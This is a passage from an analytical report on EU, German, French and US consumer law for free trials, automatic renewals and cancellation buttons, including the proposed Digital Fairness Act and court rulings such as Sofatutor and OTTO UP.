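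Whether these fines would deter the app's operator depends on how much it gains. If it charged 400,000 people €60 each, it took €24 million, three times the most that the 20 countries could fine it. The Commission's maximum fine of €30 million would exceed that gain by €6 million. But if the operator thought its chance of receiving the maximum fine was below 80%, it would still expect to profit, unless it also had to refund customers. For a scheme like this, refunds and the likelihood of an investigation probably matter more than another percentage point on the fine.

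If an authority cannot obtain turnover figures, the maximum fine under national law would have to be at least €2 million. This gives small traders a reason to disclose their turnover, because 4% of a €5 million turnover is only €200,000. If a country set the maximum at exactly €2 million, however, companies with turnover above €50 million could lower their maximum fine by withholding their accounts.

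The Commission's new role depends on Parliament and the Council adopting both the Digital Fairness Act and the new cooperation regulation. If they adopted only the Act, the subscription rules would apply across the EU, but the Commission would lack the powers that Article 30(4) refers to. If they adopted only the regulation, the rules on unfair selling would remain in a directive that the Commission cannot enforce.

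### Overlap, red tape and weak enforcement

CCIA's main complaint is that the Act adds duties in areas that the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online intermediaries), the Consumer Rights Directive and data protection law already cover. For subscriptions, this overlap is fairly small. Article 10 borrows its wording from the Digital Services Act, but that law's ban on deceptive design applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which normally excludes a gym that sells memberships on its own website. The ban also excludes practices covered by the 2005 directive or data protection law. The Consumer Rights Directive does not require renewal reminders or a button for later cancellation. CCIA has a stronger case on addictive design, which the Commission also addressed in its September 2026 proposal for an EU KIDS Act.

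Albane Vannier, a policy manager at CCIA Europe, calls the result an "enforcement maze". According to Peters, data protection, consumer protection and market surveillance authorities would oversee similar practices under different laws. Peters gives AI chatbots and agents, addictive design and personalised advertising as examples, but not subscriptions. A missing renewal reminder would normally concern only consumer authorities. Even so, a company could face questions from both a national authority and the Commission about the same trial offer. The retail associations EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe welcome a stronger role for the Commission, provided its powers are clearly defined and proportionate.

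Many companies also argue that the EU should enforce its existing rules before adding others. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others said in the 2025 consultation that current law already dealt with the harms. The retail associations cite their own 2024 study, which found the existing framework largely fit for dealing with dark patterns. CCIA adds that only a week before the proposal, the Commission had promised in its 2027 work programme to focus on implementing and enforcing existing law.

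The Commission responds that the Fitness Check found both gaps in the law and weak enforcement. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal* presents the package as a way to strengthen the rules and their enforcement together. The industry group CCIA wants lawmakers to improve cross-border enforcement through the new cooperation regulation without reopening consumer law, but that would leave the rules on unfair selling in a directive, so the Commission could not enforce them itself.

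This answer justifies converting the old directive but not adding nearly twenty new obligations. The EU could have moved the existing rules into a regulation, let the Commission enforce them for five years, and then looked at which problems remained. That might have dealt with the worst cancellation obstacles, though not with forgotten trials and renewals.

The retail associations say that the Act's red tape would mostly burden trustworthy retailers while sellers outside the EU go on ignoring the rules, and Bitkom takes a similar position. The legal representative is meant to help by giving authorities someone in the EU to deal with, though a seller that ignores consumer law may not appoint one. The Commission also points to its simplification directive, which would reduce the information that traders must repeat for in-app purchases and clarify how consumers can cancel digital media subscriptions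 during the withdrawal period. These changes may help app developers and publishers, but they wouldn't offset the cost of a new reminder system for a small gym.

### The academics' objections

Sibony and her co-authors broadly support the reform but think the Commission's power to update the blacklist is too narrow, because it would cover only digital practices. If gyms began to accept cancellations only in person, on weekday mornings, the Commission could not add that practice to the list, though it could add an equivalent practice on a website. Sibony and her co-authors would move the power to Article 5 so that it covered the whole blacklist.

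A wider power would intensify the constitutional dispute over delegated acts. Until now only Parliament and the Council could change the list, and a new entry makes a practice illegal for every trader in the EU. One argument for the wider power is that either institution can block a delegated act before it takes effect or withdraw the power altogether. The case for a narrower power is that ordinary legislation can keep up with offline tricks because they change slowly, whereas a company can redesign its cancellation screens in an afternoon.

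Their criticism of the title, which they would have changed to Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation, is less serious for consumers. According to the explanatory memorandum, the old directive's provisions carry over with the same level of protection, so offline customers should not lose any. But a gym owner could easily assume from the words "digital fairness" that the law does not apply to gyms.

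### The 12-month lead time

Under Article 40, the Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls this short for a law that requires companies to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet. A subscription business would have to build a cancellation route, train staff to answer customers, and change its payment system so that trials no longer become paid subscriptions automatically. A firm that rents its subscription software would have to wait for the supplier to do much of this.

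On the other hand, companies already have the draft and will be able to read the final text before the 12 months begin. Markus estimates that the Act could apply in 2029, which would mean it enters into force in 2028, well over a year after the proposal. Companies that sell in Germany or France should already have a cancellation button, which they could adapt for other countries. A longer wait would also cost consumers money, since trials could keep turning into paid contracts in the meantime.

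The lead time could vary by rule. Stopping an automatic charge is probably easier than redesigning every screen in an app, so the trial rule could apply after 12 months and the broader design rules after 18 or 24. Small firms could get more time than large ones. Lawmakers would also need to decide how the rules apply to existing contracts. If the reminder duty covered only new contracts, a customer who subscribed a month before the Act applied could keep renewing for years without a reminder.

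### Parliament and the Council

The proposal is at the start of the ordinary legislative procedure. As of 12 November 2026, the day after publication, neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position. In February, the Council had adopted conclusions recognising a need to close gaps in consumer law, but they do not commit governments to any particular rule on trials or renewals.

Parliament's consumer protection committee discussed the Act on 9 November. In the debates Ströbele Romero describes, members disagreed with the Commission about addictive design and questioned how the law defines vulnerable consumers. Van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, warned of a "historic mistake" in leaving addictive features on by default. Christel Schaldemose, a Social Democrat, said most people can be deceived online, and Jeannette Baljeu of the liberal Renew group made a similar point.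 There is no sign yet of a dispute in either institution over the subscription rules. The earlier Parliament resolutions listed in the memorandum concentrated on other subjects, such as loot boxes, influencers and targeted advertising.

The disagreement about vulnerability should matter less for trials and renewals, because a trader would owe every customer the same reminder. The disagreement about defaults could extend to trials and renewals. Katarina Barley, another Social Democrat, argues that making users responsible for switching off addictive features is not enough. The same reasoning would support a rule that subscriptions lapse unless the customer renews them. Publishers are likely to press instead for an exception that lets their trials keep converting automatically into paid subscriptions.

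## Existing EU law and the Sofatutor judgment on free trials

Companies can turn a free trial into a paid subscription without asking again because EU law protects customers mainly at the start of a contract. The company has to explain the price before the customer signs up, and she then normally has 14 days to withdraw. If the company gave the right information, it can charge her card when the trial ends. EU law does not require it to remind her first, as the law firm Hamlins points out.

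### What a company must disclose before the order

Article 6 of the Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to state, among other things, the total price and the conditions for withdrawing before an online contract binds the customer. For a subscription, they must also state the cost per billing period. If the contract renews automatically, the trader must also state how long each renewal period lasts and what it costs, according to Inside Privacy.

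A company could hide this information in its terms and conditions, so Article 8 requires it to show the most important points, including the price and duration, prominently and directly before the customer places the order. If she orders by pressing a button, the label must consist only of the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. Otherwise the contract does not bind her, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court.

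The button rule could be powerful against free trials. Suppose the button that starts Marta's language course reads "Start my free month". Pressing it also commits her to paying €60 in October unless she cancels, so the rule seems to apply, yet the label does not mention payment. If a court agreed, she would owe nothing and could demand her money back without proving that the label had misled her. Article 20 of the Digital Fairness Act may not offer such a simple remedy. To use the button rule, though, she would have to know about it and pursue a company that already had her money.

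These rules do not protect Marta if the button is correct and she understood the price on 1 September but has forgotten about it by 1 October.

### The right of withdrawal

A customer can withdraw by sending a standard form or any other clear statement, such as an email. She pays only in proportion to her use, so if she withdraws from a €15 monthly subscription after 10 days of a 30-day month, she owes €5. According to Freshfields, 30% of participants in the Fitness Check's consultation said that traders had charged them for the whole month instead.

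Traders who fail to mention the right of withdrawal face a heavier penalty. The customer gets another 12 months to withdraw. If the trader informs her before then, the period ends 14 days later. She also pays nothing for the services she received in the meantime. Freshfields reports that only 54% of traders gave consumers the required information before the contract, so many companies may face this penalty. But customers who do not know about the right are unlikely to learn that they have an extra year to use it.

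### The Sofatutor case

Sofatutor, a German company, sells online lessons for schoolchildren, including in Austria. New customers could use the service free for 30 days and cancel at any time during that period. If they did not cancel, a paid subscription began, and when it ended it renewed automatically for a fixed term.

The Austrian consumer association VKI argued that customers should be able to withdraw when they signed up, again when the trial became a paid subscription, and again when the subscription renewed. It asked the courts to make Sofatutor inform customers of the later rights too. A commercial court in Vienna agreed in June 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision in March 2022. VKI then appealed to the Austrian Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the automatic extension of an online contract gives the consumer a new right of withdrawal.

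The Austrian Supreme Court noted that, according to the preparatory documents for Austria's law, extending a fixed-term contract could trigger a new right. But the Court of Justice had ruled in 2020, in a case about a German savings bank, that an addendum changing only the interest rate on a loan was not a new contract for financial services. The full judgment, published in Danish as *Domstolens dom* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), recounts this background. The judges treated the Austrian question as covering both the end of the free trial and later renewals.

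The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 5 October 2023 that the customer is in principle entitled to withdraw only once, with one exception. If the company did not tell her clearly and explicitly at sign-up that she would have to pay after the free period, she gets a new right of withdrawal when that period ends, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-565/22* (2023).

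The Court began with the purpose of the right of withdrawal, which is to give people who buy at a distance time to test the product and reflect, because they cannot examine it first. It applied this idea to services as well as goods. A customer who is told before signing up that a free month will lead to a paid year can consider the whole arrangement during the first 14 days, so the Court saw no reason to let her withdraw again later. It made an exception for cases where the company did not make the payment clear, because the customer then never had a chance to consider the paid contract.

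The ruling also prevented Austria from giving consumers more protection, because the Consumer Rights Directive generally forbids member states to set stricter or looser rules on the matters it covers. A national court therefore cannot add a second withdrawal period just because it thinks consumers need one.

The table below applies the judgment and the directive's information rules to Marta's 30-day trial, which starts on 1 September 2026, and to the €60 charge on 1 October.

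| What the company did at sign-up | Last day to withdraw | Can Marta undo the €60 charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the later payment and the right of withdrawal | 15 September 2026 | No |
| Explained the right of withdrawal but not the later payment | 15 October 2026 | Yes, minus up to €2.47 for 15 days' use |
| Explained the later payment but not the right of withdrawal | 15 September 2027 | Yes, in full |

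(The second row assumes that the new period starts on the first paid day.)

In the second case, Marta may struggle to prove what the sign-up page looked like on 1 September, especially if the company has redesigned it since. A consumer association that keeps screenshots would find it easier to bring the case.

### Was the Court right?

The Court's reasoning is fairly convincing if the right of withdrawal is meant to let people test what they have bought. Sofatutor's customers had 30 days to try the lessons without paying, more than twice the withdrawal period, and could cancel at any time. They would have learned little more about the product in another 14 days.

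But a second withdrawal period would have helped people who forgot to cancel. They are much more likely to notice a charge than the approaching end of a trial, and under VKI's interpretation they could have withdrawn after seeing it. Marta would have lost at most €2.47 instead of €60.

*CJEU rules on the right of withdrawal in the subscription economy* (2023), a commentary on a consumer law blog, criticises the Court for overlooking this problem, particularly for renewals. It points out that the directive also gives people time to reconsider after a doorstep sale, because the seller may have taken them by surprise. A renewal can surprise a customer too, and when she signed up she may not have been able to predict her needs a year ahead.

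If customers could withdraw shortly after an annual renewal, a company would lose little that it was entitled to count on, apart from money paid by people who had missed the cancellation deadline. The company might object that it offers a lower annual price because customers commit for the year, but a customer who withdraws a week after a renewal could have left for free shortly before it.

The commentary accepts that withdrawal cannot solve the problem under current law and suggests looking at reminders and termination rights instead.

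The Court's reasoning is also an argument against giving a new 14-day withdrawal period to someone who accepts a paid subscription under Article 20, because a customer who has used the service for a month and sees the price again is better informed than most buyers. The directive's wording would still support a new period if the customer's acceptance counts as a new contract.

### The online withdrawal function

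Since 19 June 2026, Article 11a of the Consumer Rights Directive, added by Directive 2023/2673, has required traders that sell online to provide an electronic withdrawal function. Its label must read "withdraw from contract here" or an equally clear phrase. The customer first confirms her details and then confirms the withdrawal.

The trader must then promptly send her a confirmation with the content of her notice and the time she submitted it, according to the Finnish European Consumer Centre's guidance, *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*. If she withdraws ten minutes before midnight on the last day, the confirmation proves that she met the deadline. She can still withdraw by form or email. The function should help people like the 29% in the Fitness Check who, Freshfields reports, could not contact the trader when they wanted to withdraw.

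The withdrawal function does not help someone in month five, such as Marta on 20 January 2027, because her right of withdrawal ended in September. The company has to provide the function only during the withdrawal period, so it may already have removed the button from her account. If the button is still there, the company might choose to treat a notice sent through it as a termination and stop the renewal in October 2027, but the rules on the withdrawal function do not require this.

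But companies have already built much of what they would need for a termination button. They would have to keep the existing button available for longer and calculate a different end date, which should cost less than designing a new system.

### Streaming subscriptions and the simplification directive

When streaming companies ask customers to waive the right of withdrawal, they rely on an exception for digital content that is not supplied on a physical medium. The customer must agree to immediate access and acknowledge that she will lose the right. Without this exception, someone could watch a film one evening and withdraw from the contract the next morning.

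Sky Österreich, an Austrian broadcaster, required online customers to give such a waiver before subscribing to its sports and entertainment packages. A consumer association challenged the term, and in July 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that the exception does not cover a streaming offer that goes beyond the stable supply of specific content. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-234/25* (2026), gives the example of a service that recommends programmes based on what the customer has watched. Such a service is a "digital service", so the customer keeps the 14-day right of withdrawal.

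The Austrian Supreme Court still had to check whether Sky's offer fits this description. Most large streaming services probably do, since they constantly change their catalogues and recommend programmes. A single film or e-book would presumably remain digital content. According to Inside Privacy, the rules for services apply in doubtful cases because the Court interprets the exception strictly.

The ruling leaves companies some protection against customers who watch a lot and then withdraw. They can charge for the period of use or, where appropriate, for the economic value of what the customer watched. If a football fan subscribes for €30 a month, watches a cup final and withdraws the next day, two days' use in a 30-day month comes to €2, but the match may be worth much more. Charging for the value of the match seems fairer in this case. But if a company could put a high value on every film,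 a customer might owe almost a full month's fee after one evening and save very little by withdrawing.

The simplification directive, COM(2026) 1110, may deal with this question, because its amendments to the Consumer Rights Directive include the clearer rules on leaving digital media subscriptions. The published accounts, including EUbusiness's, do not quote the relevant article, so it is unclear whether the change concerns the waiver, the payment for use or only the procedure.

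During the 2025 consultation, the Commission was considering "rebalancing" the right of withdrawal for audio and video streaming, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The word suggests a concession to companies, which had more reason to want one after the Sky ruling. But the Commission also says the amendments would reduce administrative burdens while maintaining consumer protection. Letting streaming companies exclude withdrawal again would be hard to reconcile with that statement. A formula for calculating what customers owe when they withdraw would fit it better, especially if it capped the amount so that withdrawal remained worthwhile.

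### Obstructed cancellation

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive can help a customer after the withdrawal period because it covers a company's conduct before, during and after a sale. Its rules on misleading practices apply when a company hides the recurring cost or does not make clear that a free trial leads to a subscription. Article 9, on aggressive practices, is more useful for cancellation because it covers disproportionate obstacles that a company imposes on customers who want to use their contractual rights.

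Giving up on a cancellation counts as a decision under the directive's average-consumer test, because the definition includes choosing not to exercise a contractual right. If a company makes customers cancel by phoning a busy hotline on weekday mornings, an authority could therefore argue that a typical customer would put off the call and keep paying.

Section 4.2.7 of the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive sets out the principle that leaving should be as easy as joining. A company that ignores this principle may be committing an aggressive practice or a misleading omission, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025).

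A court that accepts that cancelling should be as easy as joining must still decide what to compare. A new customer may need eight screens to join a video service on its website, while an existing customer with a stored card can add the same subscription with one press of a television remote. If both cancel on the website in four steps, cancelling is easier than joining for the new customer but harder for the existing one. The court must also decide whether to count clicks, measure time or judge how clearly the page explains each choice.

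Article 9 is also limited to obstacles outside the contract. If Marta has agreed to pay for a year, the company can make cancelling easy and still hold her to the remaining months. She would have to challenge the 12-month term itself, for example under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive. The newer Digital Markets Act bans unfair conditions for leaving a service, but only for the core services of the largest online platforms.

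Enforcement has nevertheless worked in at least one prominent case. Osborne Clarke reports that Amazon changed its complicated procedure for cancelling Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and streaming, after discussions with the network of national consumer authorities. From July 2022, customers in the EU could cancel Prime in two clicks.

This was a good result for Prime members, and it shows that a large company can offer a short cancellation process. But it came from negotiations, so no court decided whether two clicks were necessary or four would have been enough. Another company could not infer its own obligations from what Amazon agreed to do, and an authority that wanted the same change elsewhere would have to negotiate again or go to court.

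Osborne Clarke would rather have more precise guidance on the existing rules than new obligations. This is a reasonable alternative for cancellation, since the Commission could publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable screens much faster than Parliament and the Council can pass a law. Guidance would do little about forgotten trials, because it cannot add a duty to ask the customer again.

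## Cancellation buttons and renewal limits in Germany and France

Germany and France already have national rules on forgotten renewals and obstructed cancellations. Both require companies that sell subscriptions online to let customers cancel online. Germany also limits how long a renewed contract can bind the customer, while France requires companies to warn customers before a renewal.

### The German cancellation button

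The German parliament added the cancellation button requirement to a consumer contracts law in 2021, although neither of the government's drafts had contained it. The requirement took effect on 1 July 2022. Section 312k of the Civil Code, *Termination of consumer contracts in electronic commerce*, applies to companies whose websites let consumers sign up for a continuing paid service, such as Marta's language course.

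The cancellation button requirement also covers contracts made before July 2022 if the company still sells the same contract online, according to *Fair Consumer Contracts Act in the Domain Industry*, a guide from the German internet industry association eco. The wording suggests that someone who joined a gym at the front desk can also use the button if the gym sells that membership on its website. Financial services are exempt from the requirement, but the law firm Noerr (2026) notes that Germany's version of the EU withdrawal function does cover them. A customer who opens a paid bank account online therefore gets a button to withdraw from the contract but no button to cancel it later.

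Suppose Marta lives in Germany and wants to cancel on 20 January 2027, during her first paid year. She looks for a legible button labelled "cancel contracts here" or something equally clear. The button must take her directly to a confirmation page, with no survey or half-price offer in between.

On the confirmation page, Marta identifies herself and the contract, and enters when it should end and where to send the receipt. She also chooses between an ordinary termination and an extraordinary one, which ends a contract early for a serious reason, such as a major breach by the company. She has to give a reason only for an extraordinary termination. She then submits the notice by clicking a button marked "cancel now". If she leaves the date blank, the contract ends on the earliest possible date, which in her case is 30 September 2027.

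In Germany, a consumer who uses the cancellation button must be able to save her notice with the date and time. The company must immediately send her an electronic confirmation of what she submitted, when it arrived and when the contract will end. The law presumes that the notice arrived as soon as she pressed the button, so a company that denies receiving it has to prove that it didn't arrive.

The German text, which the fitness industry association DSSV reproduces in *Kündigung von Verbraucherverträgen im elektronischen Geschäftsverkehr* (2022), also requires the buttons and the confirmation page to be permanently available and "directly and easily accessible". Much of the case law concerns the requirement of direct and easy access.

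### The one-month limit and the penalty for a missing button

For contracts signed since 1 March 2022, a company can require at most one month's notice to cancel at the end of the first term, according to *Terminating your mobile phone contract & co. cleverly*, a German consumer advice page from Verbraucherzentrale. If the customer misses that deadline and the contract renews, she can leave at any time with a month's notice. Previously, companies could renew a contract for a year and require three months' notice. The first term can still last up to two years.

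If the company does not provide the buttons and the confirmation page as Section 312k requires, the customer can terminate the contract at any time without notice, even during the first term.

The table shows what Marta would pay in Germany for the year in which she cancels, assuming she gets back the price of the unused days.

| Marta cancels on | Lawful button | No lawful button |
|---|---|---|
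| 20 October 2026, in the first paid year (€60) | €60.00 | €3.29 |
| 20 October 2027, after the renewal (€96) | €13.38 | €5.25 |

If the company had a lawful cancellation button, the renewed contract would end on 20 November 2027, after 51 of its 366 days. Marta would get back €82.62 even if she had ignored a renewal reminder from the company.

The penalty is worth €56.71 to her in the first year but only €8.13 after the renewal, because by then she could leave at a month's notice anyway. The penalty adds almost nothing for a streaming service that customers can cancel every month. It is most useful against companies that sell contracts with long initial terms, such as gyms and mobile networks.

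Scheuch and Makowski (2025) write in *„Kündigungsbutton“-Pflicht auch bei einmaliger Leistungspflicht des Verbrauchers*, an article in a Bonn law journal, that a company can also end the penalty by fixing its website. A customer could in theory claim damages if she would have cancelled earlier with a button, but she would have to prove this, and they think such claims are realistic only if courts make the proof much easier. She also has to know about the penalty, and a customer who finds no button may well conclude that she can't cancel.

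### What German courts have required

Companies complained early on that the new section was unclear. People from Sky, Vodafone and Telefónica contributed to the *Praxisleitfaden zur Umsetzung der digitalen Kündigungsschaltfläche auf Webseiten* (2022), a practical guide that the industry association Bitkom published before the rule took effect. Courts have since answered some of the design questions, mostly in favour of consumers.

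The Cologne Regional Court ruled on 29 July 2022, four weeks after the rule took effect, that a telecoms company may not make customers enter their password before cancelling, the law firm Oppenhoff reports. People often forget the password for a service they no longer use. Although a password protects customers against someone else cancelling their contract, the confirmation page already asks them to identify themselves, for instance with a customer number.

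A dispute about the broadcaster Sky concerned the visibility of the cancellation button on its website. The button was small and grey, while another button had a blue background, according to Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen (2023), a regional consumer association. In March 2025 the Munich Higher Regional Court ruled in what appears to be the appeal in the same case. The site showed the button only after the visitor clicked on "show more links", and it then appeared among many other links, such as the terms of use. The court held that an average consumer would not expect to find the button there and would struggle to spot it even after clicking, according to the judgment on the state's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025). The court did not require the cancellation button to match the design of the sign-up button.

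This standard seems reasonable. A company has good reason to make "subscribe" more prominent than "cancel", since most visitors to its home page aren't there to cancel. The cancel button can be grey as long as customers who want to cancel can find it quickly.

An otherwise lawful cancellation button can still fall short because of the text around it. In *Anforderungen an die Gestaltung einer Kündigungsschaltfläche* (2026), the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) considered a site that had a button for cancelling without logging in but also told customers they could cancel in their account. The court found that this message, together with the site's design, would keep the average customer from looking for the button. In another case, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW argued that a button marked "end subscription" was unclear because a second one nearby was marked "information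 on cancelling". The association has a point about the second button, which many people would try first, but its objection to the words "end subscription" is weaker because hardly anyone would misunderstand them.

The most important ruling so far came from the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, on 22 May 2025. The online retailer OTTO sold a programme, OTTO UP, that gave customers free delivery and other benefits for a year for a single payment of €9.90. The membership ended automatically, and a consumer association sued because OTTO offered no cancellation button.

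The Hamburg Higher Regional Court had sided with OTTO. In its view, parliament wanted to protect people from a "cost trap", in which they owe more and more because they cannot easily leave. A customer who pays €9.90 once knows the full cost from the start and owes nothing more, so she has no reason to cancel.

The Federal Court disagreed, holding that a contract is a continuing one if the company has to keep providing the service, however often the customer pays. A customer who lawfully ends such a contract early can normally recover the price of the remaining time, so every day of delay reduces her refund. OTTO objected that customers can lose refunds in the same way under one-off contracts, such as those with a builder, which do not require a cancellation button. The court answered that parliament had left those contracts out because ending them can have legal consequences that consumers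 do not foresee.

Scheuch and Makowski find the court's use of "cost trap" open to criticism, because people normally don't know they are falling into a trap, and OTTO's customers knew the price. They still support the result, because the button only makes existing cancellation rights easier to use, so there is little reason to reserve it for customers who misjudged the cost.

Their argument is convincing, though the button will rarely help someone in OTTO's programme. A customer who has bought a fixed year usually cannot leave early without a serious reason, and the most she could recover is less than €9.90. The ruling matters more for expensive contracts. Scheuch and Makowski would apply it to "lifetime" subscriptions to language courses or VPNs (services that hide a user's internet connection), for which a customer may pay a large sum in advance. If the company has no button, she could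 leave under the penalty and ask for part of her money back. The law firm Noerr concludes in *Cancellation button in online sales* (2025) that courts generally read section 312k broadly in favour of consumers.

Other businesses can also imitate the button. Pluto B.V., a Dutch firm that uses the name Termination Experts, charged consumers for cancelling their subscriptions with other companies and took their orders through its own "cancellation button". The regional court in Karlsruhe ordered it to stop (Landgericht Karlsruhe, 2026). This was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not contest the case, so it carries less weight as a precedent. Still, someone who searches online for a way to cancel her gym membership could end up paying another company for what she could do herself on the gym's website.

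### How many companies comply

The vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, checked 2,995 websites on 2 November 2022, four months after the cancellation button became compulsory. Its *Verbraucherprobleme mit dem Kündigungsbutton* (2023) reports that 72% had no lawful button. The vzbv repeated the check on 28 June 2023, and its *Ein Jahr Kündigungsbutton* (2023) reports that 1,713 of the 2,946 sites that remained (58%) had no lawful button.

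The vzbv used a script to find sites that sold subscriptions and search them for phrases such as "cancel contract" or "end membership". The script looked only at the home page and pages directly reachable from it, because the law requires the button to be easily accessible. It could miss a button with unusual wording, so in 2022 staff checked every apparent failure by hand. In 2023 they checked only 50, so the 2023 figure may slightly overstate the problem.

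The script could not tell whether a button worked. Some of the 354 people who answered a vzbv appeal for bad experiences had submitted their notice but received no confirmation, and the company kept charging them. The figures also give a small yoga studio as much weight as a mobile network with millions of customers, so they do not show how many consumers lack a button.

Some sites had no cancellation button. Others put it at the very bottom of the page in dark grey on light grey, or behind a link marked "Support". Telecoms customers in particular reported that companies made them confirm the cancellation by phone and used the call to offer them a new deal.

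In 2022, 37% of the sites with a button had compulsory fields in their cancellation forms, and those forms had eight on average. That many may be lawful, because a name, an address and a contract number can easily take up six fields. But one magazine publisher required a telephone number, which it hardly needed to identify subscribers and could use to call them with an offer.

Companies did better on renewal terms. In October 2023 consumer organisations reported on the small print of more than 800 companies and found unlawful renewal or notice clauses at 116, about one in seven. The shares were highest for subscriptions to clothing and everyday goods (35%), dating services (34%), and gyms and fitness courses (27%), according to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg. The organisations had sent formal warnings to 85 of the 116 companies.

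Only 2% of telecoms companies had unlawful clauses. Verbraucherzentrale Brandenburg (2023) notes that this sector's rules began earlier, in December 2021, and also cover older contracts. A phone company therefore has no reason to keep two sets of terms, whereas a gym may still have members on old terms.

Correcting a sentence in the small print probably costs less than building a new cancellation process, which may explain part of the difference between 14% and 58%. But a company with lawful terms can still bill customers unlawfully, and a gym could still refuse to release a member who does not know her rights.

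### The French button and renewal warning

France has required an online termination function since 1 June 2023. It must be free, and customers who did not sign up online can also use it if the company now sells contracts online. Freshfields reports that the Commission's Fitness Check counted three clicks to cancel in France and two in Germany. The extra click in France is probably due to a summary page where customers can check their details before sending the notice.

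Under France's older Châtel Law, a company must tell customers about an upcoming renewal between one and three months in advance, according to ECC-Net. Under Article L215-1 of the French Consumer Code, these months run back from the last day on which the customer can refuse the renewal. If Marta lived in France and had to refuse by 31 August 2027, the company would have to warn her between 31 May and 31 July.

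If the company sends no proper warning, the same article lets the customer cancel free of charge at any time after the renewal and get back what she has paid for the remaining period. Italy has a similar rule, which requires a written reminder at least 30 days before the renewal.

French law therefore protects customers who were not warned about a renewal, while German law also protects those who were warned and forgot. If Marta's contract renews on 1 October 2027 and she cancels on 20 October, in France she would owe about €5 if the company had failed to warn her, but the full €96 if it had warned her and she had forgotten. In Germany she would owe about €13 either way. The German rule is better for forgetful customers and avoids having to prove whether an email arrived. The French rule is better for companies that want to rely on a full year's income, because they can secure it by sending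 one message on time. A country could also adopt both rules together.

### What would happen to these rules under an EU regulation

The Digital Fairness Act would introduce its own termination button and renewal reminder, so lawmakers have to decide what happens to the national versions. The 2005 directive the Act would replace is a "maximum harmonisation" law, as the European Commission notes, so it generally bars stricter national rules within its field. Germany and France could still regulate subscriptions because the directive leaves contract law to them. Scheuch and Makowski point out that section 312k does not rest on any EU directive.

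The Act would move the boundary by adding rules on contract fairness wherever a company's conduct counts as a commercial practice. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the official case for a regulation includes reducing "gold-plating", or adding national requirements to EU rules. The blog lists four areas where existing national derogations would remain, and subscriptions are not among them. None of the published accounts quotes a clause on stricter national subscription rules, so the table below can only apply the logic of the current directive.

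| National rule | Mainly concerns | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| German and French cancellation buttons | How companies behave | EU button replaces them |
| French renewal warning | How companies behave | EU reminder replaces it |
| Right to leave if the button or warning is missing | The contract | Could survive, but would need rewriting |
| German one-month limit after renewal | The contract | Probably survives |

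Germany would struggle to defend its cancellation button as pure contract law. German lawyers treat section 312k as a rule on market conduct, so competitors can sue over a missing button under the law on unfair competition. The one-month limit is safer because it controls what companies may write in their standard terms, and the EU directive on unfair terms, which the Act would not repeal, allows stricter national rules.

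Companies have good reasons to want one set of rules. Freshfields argues that separate processes for each country are inefficient and sometimes unfeasible for digital services, and that consumers suffer too because their protection depends on where they live. ECC-Net also favours common rules. It finds that companies selling across borders frequently overlook national duties to send renewal notices, so a French customer of a Spanish app may never receive the notice that French law requires. Sibony and colleagues add that a regulation may reduce differences in interpretation.

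The argument about interpretation has limits. The Hamburg court and the Federal Court of Justice read the same German section in opposite ways, and the question was not settled until almost three years after the rule took effect. The EU Court of Justice could settle such disputes for all member states, but that would also take time.

The main argument for keeping national rules is that some consumers would otherwise lose money. Without the German limit or a replacement in the Act, Marta would lose the €82.62 refund in the example above if the company had sent its reminder. National rules also let countries learn from each other. The German and French buttons that ECC-Net wants the EU to copy would not exist if only the EU had been able to act. If countries could no longer set their own rules, a government that found a better answer to forgotten renewals might have to persuade 26 others before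 trying it.

Uniform rules make the most sense for buttons and reminders, because a different screen for every country costs companies money and customers gain little from two clicks instead of three. The case for uniformity is weaker for the right to leave and get a refund. Companies can grant that right without redesigning their websites, although their billing systems would have to treat customers in some countries differently. Lawmakers could extend the German one-month limit to everyone by writing it into the Act, or they could state that countries may keep such rights. If they do neither, companies will probably challenge the national rules in court, and consumers may wait years to learn whether they still have these rights.

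## The US click-to-cancel rule and the federal law that remains

The United States has had a federal law on online subscriptions since 2010, and states can add stricter rules. The law's main section is less than a page long and doesn't define its most important terms. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, adopted a detailed rule that would have required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court annulled the rule in July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with its main requirements, and the FTC has since restarted the rulemaking process.

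### The three duties in ROSCA

Companies had charged millions of Americans for unwanted memberships, according to the findings in the U.S. Congress' *Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act* (2010), usually called ROSCA. In a hypothetical example of the practice, someone buying flowers on a well-known website sees an offer that looks like part of her purchase. If she accepts, the florist passes her card number to another company, which signs her up for a membership club, gives her a free trial and then charges her until she cancels.

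ROSCA bans websites from passing on card numbers like this. Section 4 also covers every online sale with a negative option, the American legal term for an offer that treats the customer's silence as consent to be charged. Examples include subscriptions that renew automatically and free trials that turn into paid contracts. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before taking the customer's billing details, obtain her express informed consent before charging her, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges.

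ROSCA does not define a "simple" cancellation mechanism. A company could argue that a ten-minute phone call is simple because everyone knows how to use a phone. The FTC's *Negative Option Rule* (2024) also points out that ROSCA does not specify where or when a seller must explain how to cancel. The FTC considered the law clear enough for blatant violations, but found closer cases much harder to pursue, even when customers lost a lot of money.

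Section 4 does not define consent either. Congress set more precise rules for companies that make an offer in the middle of another company's sale. They must get the full card number directly from the customer and require an extra step from her, such as ticking a box. A language school selling its own course on its own website does not have to follow these rules.

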